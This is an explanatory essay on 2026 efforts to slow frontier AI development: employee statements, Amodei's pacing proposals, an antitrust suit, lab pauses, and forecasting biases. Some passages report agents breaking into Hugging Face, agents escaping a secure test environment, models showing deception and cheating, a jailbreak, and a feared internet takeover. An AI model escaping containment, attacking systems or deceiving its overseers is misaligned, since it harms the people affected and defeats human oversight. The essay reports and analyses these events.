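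In 2026 the calls to slow AI development came from inside the companies and became more modest. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for slowing automated AI development. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted these tools ready for later use and were not asking anyone to slow down yet. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that the number of signatories soon reached about 1,337, including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

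The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the criticisms that followed. Critics suspected the companies of seeking rules that would suit them, called the signatories naive about China, and wondered why the industry needed Washington to stop work that it could stop itself. Geoffrey Irving, the former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, similarly told Reuters, in the report that The Jerusalem Post published, that the companies were "overplaying the extent to which this is a pure coordination problem". The competitive pressure is real, as the example of Alder and Birch shows, but Irving is at least partly right, because Anthropic later took some steps alone.

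Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than the July statement on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved group of agents could do. Amodei proposed three steps:

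1. Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting, and that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Amodei compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models show deception and cheating, so Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

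Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the other three of the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But an endorsement on social media requires little of a company, and none of the three gave a figure for how much it would slow down.

### The antitrust dispute

Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

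American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, but a company may decide on its own to slow down. The case therefore depends on whether the chief executives made an agreement on 12 September or just expressed the same opinion. The subscribers may also struggle to show that they lost anything, since OpenAI and Anthropic both launched new models that month.

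Amodei had foreseen the problem and wanted the government to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the work could begin without one. Even if the subscribers lose, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the detailed talks that rivals need to coordinate a slowdown.

The people behind the suit also raise safety concerns. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between companies governed its safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. A law that required every developer to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem.

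### Pauses, a withheld model and a government order

OpenAI has paused work at least twice. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused parts of its frontier model development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. It also deactivated and encrypted the internal model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. On 26 September, Fortune reported that agents had again escaped a secure test environment and that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time. Two days later, OpenAI said it had held back a model more powerful than those it had released.

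Holding back a model delays public access but doesn't necessarily slow progress, because the developer can still use the model to build the next one. The pauses in training and the loss of the internal model are more likely to have slowed OpenAI's research.

The US government caused the most visible interruption. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by suspending both models entirely for several weeks. The administration then said Fable could return once Anthropic fixed a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. *AI #173*, a newsletter published a week into the suspension, argued that this was impossible because a model that can write secure code must also understand insecure code. Nolan reports that officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

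These orders show that a government can cut off customers' access to a leading model almost overnight. But they applied only to finished models, not to the training of new ones. The same administration opposed a general slowdown. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the United States could not pause because China would not, Axios reports. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears about AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

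Bessent's argument is strong against a long pause by the United States alone. It is weaker against a delay much shorter than the American lead, and it treats China's choice as fixed. If each government races only because it expects the other to, both might hold back if they could check on each other. The administration has since taken a small step in that direction by setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

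Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project accepts that the American lead is far too short for the slowdown needed, but reaches the opposite conclusion to Bessent's. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China clearly intended to race regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

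### Anthropic meets its own threshold

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research in its safety policy. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains two ways to meet it. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, which the company says its newest model is not close to doing. The other is to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

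Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. One day earlier, it had written that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model, while the later one was about the direction of the company's research.

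Outsiders can hardly check the November statement, because Anthropic does not name the future models in the filing or give the size or date of the expected acceleration, and it had kept some of its forecasts out of METR's published assessment. There is still good reason to take expectations into account, because benchmark scores reveal an acceleration only after the research behind it is done. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic admitted that it had already failed to notice one such acceleration until afterwards.

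Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop or slow down. Under its policy, the company plans to keep closer records of important development work, do more security research and test its models' alignment more systematically. The policy also makes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Twenty days later, however, Anthropic said it would wait at least six weeks before training its next model, to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. The first stage of training will now begin in January at the earliest (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). More than 100 employees are moving to safety work, and Amodei called the delay "very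 substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for research on improving later models during the first 14 days after training it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants a law that would make every developer observe a similar wait, initially for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic plans to publish a policy on the pace of its research by 15 January 2027, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026).

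### Has anything measurably slowed?

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's mathematical model to estimate what these measures would achieve.

| Measure | Median delay in the model |
|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait, kept up for every new frontier model | 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work is |
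| 60- to 90-day wait for every improvement, from January 2027 | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay has so little effect in the model because research continues in the meantime. Staff can use the time to find better methods, so the training run starts later but produces a better AI system. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. All of these numbers are rough because the model depends on its builders' judgements about how automated research will develop.

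In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait wholly inadequate. He compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85. If six more generations of Claude were enough to reach the dangerous levels, as he assumes, the waits would add up to 84 days.

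The data on AI's progress also show no slowing. METR found that progress at Anthropic sped up over a period that includes both the June suspension and the weeks after Amodei's first essay. The November measures are too recent to have had an effect. Spending has not fallen either. Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion of computing power, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, although much of that may serve customers rather than train models.

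Progress can speed up and still be slower than it would have been without any caution, and nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had not paused. An older case suggests, however, that restraint by one company does little to hold back the rest. Anthropic had a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose not to release it, but the rush to build chatbots began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

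### How worry can speed AI up

Companies and governments that expect human-level AI early have a reason to spend more on it now. Suppose an investor values the profits from human-level AI at $1 trillion on the day it arrives and discounts future money by 10% a year. Those profits are worth about $751 billion today if it arrives in three years, but about $57 billion if it arrives in 30. An investor who expects the earlier date will therefore pay 13 times as much for the same chance of success. The money buys chips and researchers, which bring the date forward, so the forecast is partly self-fulfilling.

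People who care more about safety than profit may also conclude that, if AI will arrive soon whatever they do, they should help build it. In 2011, a year after co-founding DeepMind, Shane Legg called AI the greatest risk of the century. Some of OpenAI's founders worried about leaving AGI to Google. According to *Two Anthropics*, Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, believing that powerful AI would come whether or not careful companies reached the frontier. Investors put $124 million into the company that May, and it raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026.

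Amodei's defence is that competition can also improve safety, through a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei suggests they give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few people do this, Amodei says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. But Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

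In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic encourages its rivals to copy its speed along with its safety practices. That is a bad trade if, as Mowshowitz believes, even the best safety practices still fall far short of what superintelligence would require.

The argument that AI will arrive anyway may hold for each founder but not for all of them together. If five safety-minded companies each brought human-level AI forward by three months, it would arrive more than a year sooner, even though each company's own effect was small. The argument also leaves out how a company's success affects investors' expectations. But Google and Meta had the money and the researchers to build such models without these founders, so the acceleration could be modest. Nobody has measured the acceleration, or how much the companies' safer practices have reduced the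 risk.

### Are alarming forecasts a form of marketing?

Some critics suspect that AI companies spread frightening forecasts because saying a product might end the world makes it sound worth buying. In his September essay, for example, Amodei guesses that within six to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. This warning also advertises how fast the industry's models are improving, which helps explain the critics' suspicion.

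Anthropic's share price offers some weak evidence for the charge. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites Reuters figures showing that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay and the 14-day wait. Investors may like a company that seems to be building something dangerous, but they may equally have been relieved that the wait was only 14 days. New shares also often move that much for no clear reason.

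One reply to the claim that safety warnings are marketing is that the warnings came before the profits. *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, a commentary on Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, points out that Amodei argued for regulation when OpenAI was clearly ahead and still does now that Anthropic leads. This counts against the idea that he took up the warnings to protect a lead, but it doesn't rule out marketing, since a company that is behind also needs attention. Resignations in protest, such as Jacob Coxon's, are harder to explain as marketing.

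Insiders also publicise evidence against early dates. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' human authors graded its attempts as they would conference submissions and rejected both, one of them strongly. Clark called this a somewhat bearish sign for self-improving AI arriving early.

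Motives are a poor guide to accuracy, and company leaders' past forecasts can now be checked against what happened. Benjamin Todd found them only a little too optimistic. That is a reason to add some time to the leaders' predicted dates, but if the forecasts had been only salesmanship, they would probably have been further off.

### Who becomes a forecaster?

Forecasts can be biased even if every forecaster is honest, because people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to spend their time thinking about it. Suppose that half of 1,000 researchers expect it before 2040 and half expect it later. If 10% of the first group and 2% of the second take up forecasting or safety work, that makes 50 people from the first group and 10 from the second. A survey of these 60 people would find that 83% expect human-level AI before 2040, although the 1,000 researchers are evenly split.

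This probably explains part of the gap between the safety leaders' dates and the expert panel's much later ones. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the panel, because superforecasters, who are not selected for an interest in AI, gave almost the same AGI forecast as the panel's experts.

Selection can also push survey forecasts later. A person who expects human-level AI within five years may leave academic research for a company and stop answering surveys, or may have signed an agreement not to discuss what they have seen. The people who select themselves may also be right. Someone who follows AI closely because they expect human-level AI soon also learns more about it, so a survey that excluded such people would lose some knowledge along with the bias. Since about 2024, most wrong forecasts have underestimated AI's progress, whereas we would expect overestimates if anxious forecasters were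 pulling the dates forward.

### Do builders play down the risk?

Companies are also accused of the opposite, making AI sound safer than they believe it is. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing for investors, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. Yet on Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's main business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

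In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that signs pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR reviewed the report and calculated from figures in the private version that the factor was 1.97. The public statement was true, but METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed its threshold in July.

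Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals in several states to require outside audits. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents.

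The companies also allow some alarming public statements. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly in September that the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade was above 10%, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A company determined to hide the danger would be unlikely to keep him in that job. Warnings in an investor document are weaker evidence of candour, because investors can sue a company that omits a known risk.

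The charges of marketing and of playing down risk can both be true, because a company gains if people think its models will soon be very capable but loses if people think they will be uncontrollable. Its forecasts of human-level AI are therefore more likely to be too early than too late, and its published ratings of its own risks are more likely to be too low.

### Why a forecast should say whether it assumes a slowdown

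A forecast of when human-level AI will arrive depends on judgements about both technology and politics. Suppose two forecasters agree that there is a 70% chance of human-level AI by 2035 if nobody slows it down, and a 20% chance if governments do. If the first thinks a slowdown is 10% likely and the second thinks it is 60% likely, their overall forecasts for 2035 will be 65% and 40%.

- First forecaster: 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20% = 65%
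- Second forecaster: 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%

Some of the gap between published forecasts may come from different expectations about governments rather than about AI. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about AGI had no such condition, so a panelist who expected a treaty to slow AI should have given a later date.

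Stating the assumption also makes a forecast easier to judge afterwards. If a forecaster warns that human-level AI will arrive in 2030, and governments respond with a pause that delays it to 2036, the forecast will look wrong even though it might have come true without the pause. If the forecaster had written "2030 unless governments intervene", it would be clear that the pause had left the forecast untested.

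Forecasters should also specify whether they are predicting when a model will exist or when it will be released. If companies withhold more of their best models for safety reasons, the scores of public models will rise more slowly even if research doesn't slow down. Forecasters who extrapolate from those scores would then give too late a date for the first human-level system, though they might still be right about when anyone outside the company could use it.
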